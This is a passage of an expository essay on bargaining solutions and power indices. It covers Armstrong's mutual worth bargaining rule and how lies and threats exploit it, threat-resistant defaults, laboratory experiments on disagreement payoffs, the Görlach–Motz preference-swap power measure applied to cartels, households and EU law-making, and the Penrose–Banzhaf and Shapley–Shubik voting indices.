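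One reply in the discussion was that the default point should come from before the stranger's offer, because accepting the offer is one of Ana's decisions and Ben would value control over that decision. With a default of 11 and 10, control of Ben is worth 22 sacks to Ana and control of Ana is worth 23 to Ben. Ana's utility has the larger weight, so she accepts the offer and takes all 33. This removes her reason to refuse, though Ben still loses his grain. The change also makes the result depend on when the two players set their default. Armstrong thought the most important open question about his rule was what happens when several players meet at different times and rescale their utilities at each meeting, and whether the order of the meetings matters.

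### How often does somebody lose?

Ana can also lose from the deal, as Ben did in the earlier variant where she lost 4 by doing the tax return. Suppose she loses 2 by doing it, as in the original example, but Ben would now lose 7 by repairing the bicycle. Control of Ana is worth only 6 to him, so he doesn't help. Ana still does, because control of Ben is worth 3 to her, which is more than the 2 she loses. She ends up at −2 and Ben at 6.

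Armstrong expected such cases to be rare. Each rescaled score is at most 1 and their sum is at least 0, so every outcome the rule selects lies in a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both players gain in half of this area. If any available outcome has a sum above 1, the selected outcome does too, so neither score can be negative. The original bargain between Ana and Ben meets this condition, with a sum of 1.17. When the repair costs 7, the highest sum is 0.33, so the condition is not met.

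The area of each part of a triangle is a poor guide to how often real outcomes fall there. One critic argued that sums above 1 need gains from trade that are large compared with everything the players could take from each other, which he thought unusual. Another gave the example of people passing in the street, who would each gain by controlling the other's wallet but often could do nothing that would benefit both. Armstrong answered that the weights are meant to cover all future dealings between two people, who belong to the same economy, and that the gains from trade across an economy are immense.

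### Do gains and losses even out?

Armstrong's defence of deals that leave someone worse off depends on the players not knowing which position they will be in. When the repair costs 7, Ana scores −0.67 in her own position and would score 1 in Ben's. If both positions are equally likely, her average is 0.17. If only deals in which nobody loses were allowed, Ben would have to repair the bicycle with probability 2/3, just enough to compensate Ana for the tax return, and her average would fall to 0.11.

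Wei Dai replied with a case in which the risk of a loss isn't worth taking. Suppose Ana has $100 and is equally likely to meet Carol, who has $101, or Dave, who has $1, and all three value money linearly. She loses $100 to Carol or gains $1 from Dave, so on average she loses $49.50. Armstrong's argument uses a rescaled score, which is −100/101 against Carol and 1 against Dave. The average is slightly above zero, so Ana gains by that measure.

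Another reader explained that this happens because the two scores are in different units. A full score is worth $101 to Ana when she faces Carol and $1 when she faces Dave, so their average means nothing to her. Armstrong answered that a player could meet any situation and its mirror image on both large and small scales. He wrote that he had assumed complete ignorance, and that if Ana knows this much about the people she will meet, she should look for a rule that suits her better. He conceded that a proper argument would need probabilities over the preferences of unknown players. Several readers doubted that anyone is so ignorant, since most people have some idea of how they compare with those they deal with.

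Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, formalizes the argument, using the version of the rule that allows only deals that leave nobody worse off. He imagines a person who expects a long series of random bargaining problems and thinks she is equally likely to take each role in them, such as landlord or tenant, employer or employee. If utilities had a common unit, her average utility would be the players' average total utility divided by the number of roles, so she would want the highest total in every problem. Because utilities have no common unit, Pivato considers only rules whose results don't depend on the units. He shows that, for a certain class of probability distributions, relative utilitarianism gives her the highest expected utility among these rules.

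A player's gain in any one bargain is r × s, where s is her rescaled score and r is what a full score is worth to her. The distribution matters because r and s may be related. Pivato's set-up draws the rescaled problem separately from the scales. If r is independent of s and has the same average in every role, her expected gain is the average of r times the average of s, and the rule that maximises the sum of the scores also maximises her expected gain. But with Carol and Dave, r is 101 when Ana loses and 1 when she wins. Such a link is hard to avoid under the MWBS, because r is what control over the other player is worth and the rule gives more weight to the player whose r is smaller. The defence therefore works for people who bargain over many kinds of things in many roles, with no steady relation between how much is at stake and who is stronger, but it gives a landlord with forty flats,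 who is hardly ever a tenant, no reason to accept the rule.

Pivato also argues for the same rule without assuming ignorance. He considers an arbitrator who thinks it equally bad for any one player to take the whole gain while the rest stay at the default. These lopsided outcomes and the lotteries between them all have a rescaled sum of 1. If the arbitrator also prefers rules that are better for everybody and treats lotteries between rules consistently, how far a deal improves on the lopsided outcomes depends only on its rescaled sum. Pivato thinks this is reasonable for a neutral arbitrator but unrealistic for the bargainers themselves. Judging by history, he thinks even champions of democracy feel their own dictatorship would be "not quite as evil" as someone else's.

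### Lying about one's preferences

So far, the rule has been working with the players' true preferences. Now suppose that in the original example, where both help, Ana claims that the tax return would cost her 4 instead of 2. The sums are then:

| Who helps | Sum if Ana tells the truth | Sum if Ana claims a cost of 4 | True gains (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Ana | 0.33 | −0.33 | −2, 6 |
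| Only Ben | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3, −1 |
| Both | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1, 5 |

The rule now selects the free repair. Ana gets 3 instead of 1, and Ben loses 1 instead of gaining 5. Her lie doesn't affect the scale of her utility function, because she doesn't do the tax return at her utopia point. Any claimed disutility above 3 would have had the same effect.

Lying can do much more than this. Shortly after proposing his rule, Armstrong (2013) showed in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that a player who knows everyone's preferences can lie to make the MWBS, the Nash solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution select any *admissible* outcome that doesn't involve a lottery. An outcome is admissible under the MWBS if its rescaled sum is above that of the default, and under the other two if it is a Pareto improvement on the default.

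In the proof, the liar understates its utility for every admissible outcome except the one it wants, until none of the others is admissible. Two of the rules also use the liar's best outcome to set the scale. If the lie would change that scale, the liar can preserve it by reporting the same top utility for an outcome the other player hates, which the rule will not select. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the liar must also adjust its stated utility for the outcome it wants, so that the deal looks even-handed. Because the Nash solution sometimes selects lotteries, the liar may have to understate the alternatives by more under that rule.

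With lotteries, the Nash solution gives Ana 4/3 and Ben 4 if both are honest. If Ana claims a cost of 4, she does the tax return with probability 0.46, and she gains about 2.1 while Ben gains 1.75. As her claimed cost approaches 18, the probability falls towards 1/6 and Ben's gain towards zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same limit. Unlike the MWBS, both rules keep Ben from ending up below the default, but they give him no other protection. Armstrong thought this vulnerability to lying was most embarrassing for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it gives up some of the total gain to be fair and a liar can still choose the outcome.

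Ben can lie too. If he claims the repair would cost him 7, he does not help, whatever Ana says. Under the MWBS, each player's stated cost determines only whether that player helps, so Ana always saves 2 by exaggerating and Ben always saves 1. If both exaggerate, neither helps, and they get the default, worth 0 to each, instead of 1 and 5. Choosing what to report is now a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the kitchen. Armstrong found that mutual lying normally leads to the default under all three rules, unless one outcome is better for both players than every other.

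These results assume that liars know what the others want and can claim any preferences. Armstrong left open whether lying pays against someone whose preferences are unknown, and whether a lie based on a rough guess would do much damage. Lying seems less harmful when there are limits on what people can claim. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who divide several goods by relative utilitarianism and may misstate their utility functions. Their stated utilities must increase with the amount of each good and cannot show increasing returns. One equilibrium gives the division they would reach by trading in a competitive market with equal incomes, subject to a technical constraint. Under some further conditions, there are no other equilibria in which the players don't randomise. So general dishonesty doesn't always destroy the deal, but it replaces the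 division that the rule was meant to produce.

### Who sets the default?

A player can also get a better deal by changing what happens if there is no deal. In the earlier example, Ana has $1,000 and Ben has $1,100. If Ana can credibly threaten to destroy $200 of Ben's money unless they agree, Ben's default falls to $900. Control of Ana is then worth $1,200 to him, while control of Ben is still worth $1,100 to her. The MWBS therefore counts a dollar for Ana more than a dollar for Ben, and gives her all $2,100. Under the Nash solution, the threat would have gained her $100.

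Because Armstrong takes the default as given, his rule needs some other theory to say what it is. Nash's 1953 model, in which the players choose their own threats, provides one. Each player commits in advance to a fallback for the case where talks fail. If the players value money linearly and can pay each other, they reach the highest total T available and share the gain equally, so that

A's payoff = (T + d_A − d_B)/2

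where d_A and d_B are the players' payoffs at the default. As before, it pays to choose a fallback that would hurt the other player more than it costs oneself. The payoffs that result when both players choose their best fallbacks are known as the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

Suppose the utilities in the kitchen game are amounts in pounds. The highest total is £4, when both flatmates clean. Each one's best fallback is to leave the kitchen dirty, so both defaults are £0 and each flatmate gets £2. If Ana can also unplug the internet router for the weekend, which would cost Ben £10 and Ana £1, she can use this as her fallback. The defaults are then −£1 for Ana and −£10 for Ben, and her payoff is (4 + 9)/2 = £6.50. They both clean, Ben pays her £4.50, and the router stays on. Ben ends up with −£2.50, so he would have been better off if they had never been able to bargain.

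In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous Diffractor objects that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing ever nastier ways to hurt each other, even if nobody uses them. If a player gains an option that it doesn't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor traces the problem to one of the CoCo value's axioms, that extra options never reduce a player's payoff. If a player's only possible action were the most damaging one, a sensible opponent would pay to avoid it. By the axiom, the player must do at least as well when it also has harmless options. But the opponent need not pay a player who could act harmlessly and chooses to threaten damage instead.

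Diffractor proposes using an equilibrium as the default instead. Each player's fallback must then be the best response to the other's, judged by what the player would get if talks failed. Ana's threat doesn't meet this condition, because if Ben refused to pay, she would save £1 by leaving the router on. The default is therefore a dirty kitchen again, and each gets £2. Diffractor would also let the players coordinate their fallbacks with a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that both can see. The resulting *correlated equilibria* are easier to compute than ordinary equilibria, and any lottery between two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

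The main difficulty is that a game can have many equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. For example, if Ana lost nothing by unplugging the router, there would be an equilibrium in which she unplugs it. The option worth $500 to its owner has this form, so the proposal needs a further rule to exclude it. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group could get on its own, since that depends on whether the others cooperate, fight or ignore one another.

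One commenter questioned the proposal's reasoning, arguing that a player who can choose in advance how to act if talks fail may profit most by committing to carry out its threat, because the other side will then give in. The commenter suggested that the default should be whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down. Nobody can observe that outcome when an agreement is reached, so one would have to assume that talks sometimes fail and learn from those cases.

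Another way to resist threats is to change how the threatened player responds. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests that a player should accept less than a fair share only if its opponent also gets less than a fair share. If bargaining fails, it should accept less than its equilibrium payoff only if its opponent does too. Ben's equilibrium payoff in the kitchen game is 0. If he paid Ana, he would get −£2.50 and she would get £6.50, so he must refuse. If she then unplugs the router, he gets −£10 and she gets −£1, which the principle permits because both are below 0. Ben loses more by refusing than by paying if Ana carries out the threat, but she has no reason to make it if she knows he will refuse.

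Armstrong also wondered about replacing the default. Ana's zero might be what would happen if Ben's decisions were made by an agent who wanted the exact opposite of what she wants, or by an agent picked at random. With the hostile agent, Ana's zero would depend on the worst Ben could do, even if he had never thought of threatening her.

### How much do real bargainers respond to the default?

Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich tested in the laboratory how much people's disagreement payoffs, the amounts they get without a deal, matter when they bargain over money. Suppose two people can share $20 and would get $8 and $2 without a deal. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both divide the remaining $10 equally, so the two people end up with $13 and $7. Under either solution, each extra dollar in one player's disagreement payoff should raise that player's share by 50 cents and lower the other's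 by the same amount.

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) drew unequal disagreement payoffs at random and changed both the payoffs and the opponents from round to round. The subjects knew both players' disagreement payoffs and the amount to be shared. An extra dollar in a player's own disagreement payoff raised that player's earnings by about 25 cents, only about half the predicted amount. This was true in early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Risk aversion could not explain the result, but a simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff could.

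Subjects might have been reluctant to exploit an advantage they received by chance. In Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, subjects earned their disagreement payoffs through a simple, repetitive task. Some pairs played a *demand game*, in which both players make one demand simultaneously and get their disagreement payoffs if the demands add up to more than the total. Other pairs could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. In about a quarter of cases, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total. An equal split would leave that player worse off, just as someone with a sure $12 would lose by agreeing to take half of $20.

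The response was weakest in the demand game when an equal split would have benefited both players. Free negotiation strengthened it, and so did a disagreement payoff above half the total, but subjects exploited their position about as fully as the theory predicts only when both were present. Anbarci and Feltovich think the equal split acts as a security blanket. In an older experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which they review, people agreed to equal splits even when one of them could have had about 80% of the money without a deal. However, those subjects bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the result.

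The MWBS would require a far stronger response. If both players value money linearly, the one with the higher disagreement payoff has the larger weight and takes the whole $20, and changing the disagreement payoffs by a few cents can transfer all of it to the other. If the rule allows only deals that leave nobody worse off, it accepts every division of the gain, as in the earlier case of two people dividing a dollar. The subjects behaved in neither way. This suggests that people would be slow to accept the rule's results when dividing money, though it doesn't prove that the MWBS is a bad rule, since Armstrong wasn't trying to predict behaviour. The experiments also provide little evidence about threats, because none of the subjects could choose to make the other's disagreement payoff worse.

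## How can power be measured by changing a player's preferences?

Anbarci and Feltovich could measure each subject's success in dollars. Economists often measure bargaining power in a similar way, by a player's share of the total, but this only works if the players are selfish and can transfer utility to each other as easily as cash. Görlach and Motz give an example in which it fails. Three allied countries have to agree on a response to foreign aggression. Country A is hawkish, B is dovish, and C wants a measured response, which is what they agree on. This outcome doesn't show whether C dictated the response or A and B compromised and C had no say.

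To measure C's influence, Görlach and Motz change C's preferences and hold everything else fixed. C has little influence if the alliance would have chosen the same response with a hawkish C, and is decisive if the alliance would have done whatever C wanted. The calculation requires a model of the negotiations that predicts an outcome for any combination of preferences.

### The formula

Görlach and Motz give a player the preferences of each other player in turn. They measure the resulting change in the outcome by how much the player would lose according to its real preferences. They divide this loss by what the player would lose if it were a *local dictator*, meaning that the outcome would be the same as if everyone shared its preferences, whatever they were. It is "local" because this has to be true only for the preferences the other players actually have.

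For player n and another player j, the fraction is

(v − v_j) / (d − d_j)

Each letter stands for player n's expected utility in a different situation:

- v: everyone has their own preferences.
- v_j: player n acts on j's preferences, and the others keep their own.
- d: everyone has n's preferences.
- d_j: everyone has j's preferences.

All four numbers use n's real utility function. Player n's power is the average of the fraction over the other players' different preferences.

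Suppose three players want the outcomes 0, 0.6 and 1 on a line from 0 to 1, and each one's utility is 1 minus the squared distance from its ideal point. A lottery picks one player to choose the outcome, and player 2, who wants 0.6, is picked with probability 0.5. With player 1's preferences, player 2 would choose 0 instead of 0.6 and lose 0.36 when picked, an expected loss of 0.18. A local dictator would lose 0.36, so player 2's expected loss is half of the dictator's. With player 3's preferences, player 2's expected loss is 0.08 and the dictator's is 0.16, which is again half. Player 2's power is therefore 0.5, the same as its probability of being picked.

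This is no longer true if the lottery sometimes picks nobody and sets the outcome to 0. A player's power is then its chance of choosing divided by the chance that any player chooses. If the lottery picks nobody 99 times out of 100 and picks player 2 the remaining time, player 2 has a power of 1. The number measures a player's share of the players' total control, which may be very small.

### Why this formula?

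Many other formulas would fit the idea of swapping preferences. Görlach and Motz prove that theirs is the only one that satisfies five axioms, for games in which the players have something to disagree about and no two players with different preferences would be equally happy under each other's rule. In plain words, the axioms are:

- A player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
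- A local dictator has a power of 1.
- If a lottery that everyone can see decides which of several games to play, a player's power is its average power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. The values of d and d_j must be the same in all the games.
- It makes no difference if the analyst also considers hypothetical preferences that none of the players has.
- If a small change of preferences in one game causes the same loss as a large change in another, the player has proportionally more power in the game with the small change.

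The proof narrows down the possible formulas. Since preferences that nobody has make no difference, power can depend only on a finite list of expected utilities. The lottery axiom implies that the formula is a weighted sum of these utilities plus a constant, as long as the values of d and d_j are fixed. A player without influence must score 0 however well off it is, so the constant disappears and only differences between utilities remain. A local dictator must score 1 whatever would happen if other people's preferences changed. The formula can therefore use only changes in the player's own preferences, and it must divide by the dictator's loss. If there are only two sets of preferences, this leaves a single formula. If there are more, the axiom about small and large changes fixes the weights, so that every swap counts equally once its loss has been divided by the dictator's.

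The axiom about hypothetical preferences is the easiest to doubt. Görlach and Motz defend it by arguing that nobody can work through every possible preference, so any longer list would be the analyst's arbitrary choice. They also point out that adding preferences nobody has does not change how the game is actually played. But the same could be said of the preferences they do consider, since player n does not have player j's preferences either.

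### Small shifts and complete swaps

*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, by Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, compares the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome" that the player could have brought about instead. For outcomes on a line, the paper shifts a player's ideal point by a tiny amount and calculates how far the outcome moves as a result.

Görlach and Motz object that a tiny shift in preferences can fail to reveal a player's influence. In their example, two players have to agree on a number. Each wants it as close as possible to its ideal point, which is 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Player 1 makes a single offer, and if player 2 rejects it, the number stays at the status quo of 2.5. Player 2 dislikes 1.5 as much as 2.5, so it accepts any offer from 1.5 to 2.5, and player 1 offers 1.5.

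If player 1's ideal point were 1.01, it would still offer 1.5, so by the marginal measure it has no power. But if it had player 2's preferences, it would offer 2, a loss of 0.5 by its real preferences. The dictator's loss is 1, because the players would agree on 1 if both had player 1's preferences and on 2 if both had player 2's. Player 1's power is therefore 0.5. If player 2 had player 1's preferences, it would accept an offer of 1, which is 0.5 further from its real ideal point than 1.5, so its power is also 0.5.

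A small shift has the opposite effect for player 2. If its ideal point rose from 2 to 2.01, it would reject anything below 1.52, so the outcome would move twice as far as the ideal point. Measured by small shifts, player 2 has all the influence in this game.

Another way to avoid small shifts is to consider every preference a player might have. Lojkine's *A general power index* (2022), which Görlach and Motz discuss, measures a player's power by the size of the set of outcomes that could result. Suppose the number in the example has to lie between 0 and 3. Depending on what player 1 wanted, the outcome could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the set has a length of 1. If player 2 can have any ideal point, but always prefers numbers closer to it, the outcomes run from 1 to 2.5, a length of 1.5. If player 2 can have any preferences at all, it might accept only 0. Player 1 would then offer 0,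 which it prefers to 2.5, and the length grows to 2.5.

| Measure | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the outcome per unit of a small shift | 0 | 2 |
| Complete swap of preferences | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the outcome set, closer is always better | 1 | 1.5 |
| Length of the outcome set, any preferences | 1 | 2.5 |

Görlach and Motz criticise Lojkine's approach because the analyst has to restrict the preferences and choose how to measure the size of a set. The last two rows show how much the restriction can matter. Their own measure avoids this by using only the preferences of the other players, but it therefore leaves out most of what a player could have wanted.

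### Power and luck

In the earlier cake example, player 1 has an expected share of 0.9, all from chance, and a power of 0. Player 2 has an expected share of only 0.1, but the formula gives it a power of 1. If player 2 wanted player 1 to have the whole cake, player 2 would lose its 0.1, which is the most a local dictator could lose, because nobody controls the other 90%.

The seemingly odd description of player 2 as all-powerful reflects an old distinction between decisiveness and luck. Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010) credit the political theorist Brian Barry with the argument that getting the result one favours depends on both. Player 1's success is entirely luck, because it would have got the same 0.9 without making any decisions. Widgrén and Napel (2012), in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, likewise define power as pivotal influence on outcomes and treat an outcome close to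 a player's ideal as often just lucky.

Other measures start from success and adjust for luck. In 1999, Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues proposed measuring how close outcomes come to a player's ideal point on average, over many possible preferences and status quos. Some players will be close to the outcome by accident, so the measure compares each player with a dummy player who has no decisions to make. In the cake game, a dummy in player 1's place would also get 0.9, so player 1 has no power by this measure too.

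A player's share and power are often equal when people divide something selfishly. Görlach and Motz prove that they are equal, taking the expected share, if nothing is wasted in any situation the formula compares. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two people proposes how to divide a cake, and the other can only accept the proposal or get nothing, each has an expected share of 0.5 and a power of 0.5. The condition fails in the other cake game because both players might agree that player 2 should have the whole cake and still be unable to make that happen.

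### May power depend on what people want?

Braham and Holler would reject all the numbers in the table because they derive power from the rules of the game alone. Napel and Widgrén answered their paper, *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, with *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They argued that people act strategically on what they know or suspect about each other's preferences, so a player's power depends on how everyone values the possible results as well as on the strategies the rules allow.

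The take-it-or-leave-it offer shows what they disagree about. Suppose player 2's ideal point were 2.5, the same as the status quo. It would reject every other number, and player 1's power would be 0. If player 2's ideal point were 1.75, it would accept any number from 1 to 2.5, so player 1 could get exactly what it wants and would have a power of 1. Because the rules are the same in both cases, Braham and Holler would have to say that player 1 has the same power whether player 2 wants to keep the status quo or change it.

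They also argued that a preference-based index ties a player's power to how much the player values the outcome. Napel and Widgrén deny assuming any such link, and the cake game supports them, because player 1 is very happy with its 90% but has no power.

A measure that uses preferences can still produce a number for the rules. In *Strategic Power Revisited*, Napel and Widgrén first compute a player's influence with everyone's preferences known, then average over the preferences people might have. If player 2's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.75 to 2.5 and player 1's is still 1, player 1's average power by the Görlach–Motz formula is about 0.39. With suitable probabilities, the same procedure reproduces the two best-known voting indices. But this doesn't give Braham and Holler everything they want, because the result depends on the probabilities as well as the rules. If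 most people in player 2's position like the status quo, the right to make the offer gives less power.

### A player who would do better with other preferences

Power can also be negative. Görlach and Motz describe three players with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1. Player 1 makes an offer to player 2. If player 2 refuses, players 2 and 3 take turns making offers until they agree. When both are very patient, they settle halfway between their ideal points, at 0.75. Player 2 will therefore accept 0.25, which is just as close to its ideal point, and player 1 offers that.

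Players 1 and 2 each have a power of 0.5, but player 3 has a power of −0.25. If player 3 had player 2's preferences, the two would settle on 0.5, so player 2 would accept nothing less and the outcome would be 0.5. Player 3 would prefer this to 0.25. If player 3 had player 1's preferences, the outcome would stay at 0.25. The two fractions are −0.5 and 0, and their average is −0.25. Player 3 does influence the outcome, but by bargaining hard with player 2, it makes player 1's low offer acceptable to player 2.

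### Cartels, couples and committees

Firms in an illegal cartel may avoid paying each other directly, because the payments could be used as evidence. They then have to bargain over how much each firm produces. If a court convicts them, it may want to know how much influence each firm had, to divide the compensation between them. Görlach and Motz assume that a firm's profit is all it gets from the cartel, and that a firm acting on a rival's preferences would stop producing. A firm's power is then its profit in the cartel divided by the profit it would make as a monopolist.

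In one example, three firms have unit costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and would make monopoly profits of about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12. If each earned 0.05 in the cartel, they would have equal shares of the profit, but their powers would be about 0.25, 0.31 and 0.41. The least efficient firm has the most power because its cartel profit is the largest fraction of its monopoly profit. A court might accept this as a sign of who shaped the agreement, but it might not want the least efficient firm to pay the largest part of the damages.

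The household application uses a model by Bertrand and colleagues. A husband and wife each divide their time between paid work and housework. Each cares about their own pay and the total housework done, and each would prefer the other to do it. The wife earns slightly less per hour. In equilibrium, the husband spends all his time on paid work. If the wife's wage is low enough, she spends all her time on housework. This is what he wants, so his power is 1 and hers is 0.

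At higher wages, the wife works part-time and gains some power, but still has less than her husband. If his wage is 1 and the weight on housework is 0.2, her power approaches 0.48 and his 0.68 as her wage rises towards his. With a weight of 0.6, the limits are 0.09 and 0.69. Even a tiny pay gap makes her the one who gives up work, and he can rely on that. Görlach and Motz suggest that modern appliances may have made couples more equal by reducing the value of additional housework.

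The measure can also isolate the effect of a single rule. Görlach and Motz compare three procedures in which a committee sends a bill to a three-member legislature that decides by majority, averaging over random ideal points and status quos. If the committee has to send a bill and the members can amend it freely, the committee has no power and each member has 0.47. If the committee can refuse to send a bill but the members can still amend any bill it sends, its power rises to 0.24, the same as each member's. If it has to send a bill but the members can't amend it, its power rises much more, to 0.64, and each member has 0.11.

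### Who has power in the European Union?

*A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) applies an earlier formula to real legislation. Like the 2024 measure, this formula swaps a player's preferences, but it counts the effect on everyone's utility and uses only the preferences of the players most opposed to that player. Its results are therefore not values of the 2024 measure.

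Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission proposes them, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, can amend or reject them. Görlach and Motz used data on 1,016 proposals between 2009 and 2019. They placed every policy on a line from less to more European integration, and estimated each institution's ideal point and patience from how often it accepted or amended proposals at each stage. They then changed the preferences or the rules in the model. These are the results for the parliamentary term from 2009 to 2014:

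| Scenario | Commission | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated preferences, actual rules | 0.040 | 0.362 | 0.058 |
| Parliament and Council exchange ideal points | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.355 |
| Commission must always propose and cannot withdraw | 0.038 | 0.363 | 0.581 |
| Older procedure, in which the Council could ignore Parliament | 0.077 | −0.005 | 0.925 |

Parliament seems to be by far the strongest of the three, but the Council's score of 0.058 is a poor measure of how much its veto matters. The Commission and the Council want similar things, and either can stop a proposal. If the Council alone changed its mind, the Commission would still block what Parliament wants, so the outcome would hardly change. When Görlach and Motz treated the Commission and the Council as a single player, that player's power was 0.631.

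In an extreme case, nobody has any power. Suppose three players want 0, 0.5 and 1, the status quo is 0.5, and each of them can veto any change. Changing any one player's preferences makes no difference, because the other two would still block every move, so all three score 0. Görlach and Motz see this as an advantage because the total shows how far the players block each other. In the EU estimates the total is only 0.46. However, the individual scores don't show who is responsible for the deadlock. Finding that out would require trying swaps for groups of players too.

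To isolate the effect of the rules, Görlach and Motz gave all three institutions the same patience and drew their ideal points and the status quo at random. Average power was 0.205 for the Commission, 0.231 for Parliament and 0.228 for the Council. Parliament leads in the table because its position is far from the other two. The older procedure still applied to about half of new proposals before the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009, so the last row of the table suggests that the treaty made a large difference to Parliament.

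These conclusions depend on the model. Görlach and Motz fitted its nine unknown quantities to 15 figures from the data and assumed that one line can represent every dispute. Two earlier studies that asked experts about the institutions' positions found that the Council was the most powerful. The experts had biases, but they reported positions directly, while Görlach and Motz inferred them from votes and delays. Görlach's website lists the EU study as separate work in progress and the general measure as a working paper. EconPapers' *Details about Nicolas Motz*, updated in June 2025, shows no journal version either.

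### What else the number depends on

The 2024 formula counts only what the player itself would lose, so it measures power to get something and leaves out power over other people. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) measures power over others with a separate number for every pair of players. It lets player i become more favourable or more hostile towards player j, and computes the proportion of the possible variation in j's payoff that i can control alone. If the number is 1, nobody else's preferences affect j's payoff.

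All these measures depend on what would happen under preferences that no one has, and this may not be determined when a game has several equilibria. When the husband and wife earn exactly the same, there is an equilibrium in which he works full time and another in which she does. If the couple follows a convention that he works full time, he has more power. If all the equilibria are equally likely, the two have equal power. Görlach and Motz allow the analyst to assign a probability to each equilibrium, but here those probabilities determine the result. In some well-known models of legislative bargaining, almost any division of resources can be an equilibrium, and they doubted in 2023 that anything could be learned about power from such a large set.

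A player's measured power can also depend on people who make no decisions. In the take-it-or-leave-it offer, both players have a power of 0.5. Adding a bystander whose ideal point is 1.75 leaves the offer at 1.5, but each player's power is now an average over two preference swaps. With the bystander's preferences, player 1 would offer 1.75 and lose 0.25, a third of the dictator's loss of 0.75. Player 1's power therefore falls to 0.42, the average of 0.5 and a third.

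The effect is larger for player 2. With the bystander's preferences, player 2 would accept an offer of 1 and lose 0.5, while a local dictator who took on those preferences would lose only 0.25. The fraction is therefore 2, which raises player 2's power from 0.5 to 1.25, more than a dictator has. The axiom about hypothetical preferences doesn't prevent this, because it covers only preferences that no player has, and the bystander counts as a player. Users of the formula have to decide who belongs in the game before calculating power, and the rules of the game may not settle that.

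## How can power be measured before anyone's preferences are known?

People who write a constitution must assign votes and vetoes without knowing what future members will want. The Görlach–Motz measure is of limited use to them because it exchanges the preferences of particular players. Braham and Holler wanted to derive power from the rules alone. At least four approaches attempt something similar. They measure the chance that a vote decides the result, the outcomes a player can guarantee, how well a player could do on random goals, or how many different results a player's actions could have. All of them need a substitute for preferences, such as an assumption about how people vote or a list of possible outcomes, and much of the criticism concerns that substitute.

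### When 49 votes are worth no more than one

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol own a company. Ana has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Carol has 1, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Ben and Carol have only 50 between them, so nothing passes without Ana. She needs the votes of either Ben or Carol. Ben therefore has no more power to pass a motion than Carol, even though he has 49 votes and she has one.

The *Penrose–Banzhaf index* is the chance that a member is pivotal if every other member votes by tossing a coin. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. Ben and Carol can vote in four ways, and Ana decides the result in all of them except when both vote no. Ben decides the result only if Ana votes yes and Carol votes no, and Carol only if Ana votes yes and Ben votes no. The index is therefore 3/4 for Ana and 1/4 each for Ben and Carol. These add up to more than 1 because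 two members can be pivotal at once. For example, if Ana and Ben vote yes and Carol votes no, either Ana or Ben could defeat the motion by switching to no.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. In their model, members declare support for a motion one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total to the quota. Ana is pivotal if she comes second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Ben is pivotal only in the order Ana, Ben, Carol, and Carol only in the order Ana, Carol, Ben. The *Shapley–Shubik index* is therefore 2/3 for Ana and 1/6 each for Ben and Carol. The members' values always add up to 1, because every order has exactly one pivotal member.

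Members seldom line up in random order, but a different assumption gives the same numbers. Suppose each motion has a popularity p, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each member independently votes yes with probability p. Ana is pivotal unless both of the others vote no, so her chance is 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3. Ben's chance is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6. The Penrose–Banzhaf index instead sets p to 1/2 for every motion, so members' opinions don't tend to agree as they do when p varies.

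The difference between the indices can be large. Suppose one shareholder has 400 of a company's 1,000 votes, 600 others have one each, and a motion needs 501. The large shareholder is pivotal if between 101 and 500 of the others vote yes. If the others all vote by coin toss, about 300 will vote yes, so the large shareholder's Penrose–Banzhaf index is practically 1. If every popularity of the motion is equally likely, every number of yes votes from 0 to 600 is equally likely too. The large shareholder is then pivotal in 400 of 601 cases, and the Shapley–Shubik index is only about 0.67.

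Banzhaf used his index to argue that the voting system of the Nassau County board in New York was unfair. The six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and he assumed that a motion needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could then pass a motion, so the other three were never pivotal, although they represented 16% of the population. But a motion apparently needed 19 votes. With that quota, the members with 7 and 3 votes are each pivotal in 9 of the 32 ways the other five members can vote, and the members with 1 vote are each pivotal in 1 of the 32.

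Critics object that people don't vote independently and at random. If Ben always votes against Ana, for example, Carol decides every motion that Ana supports, so Carol's chance of being pivotal is 1/2 instead of 1/4. The objection matters less for judging the company's rules, because the next owner of Ben's shares may agree with Ana.

### What a player can guarantee

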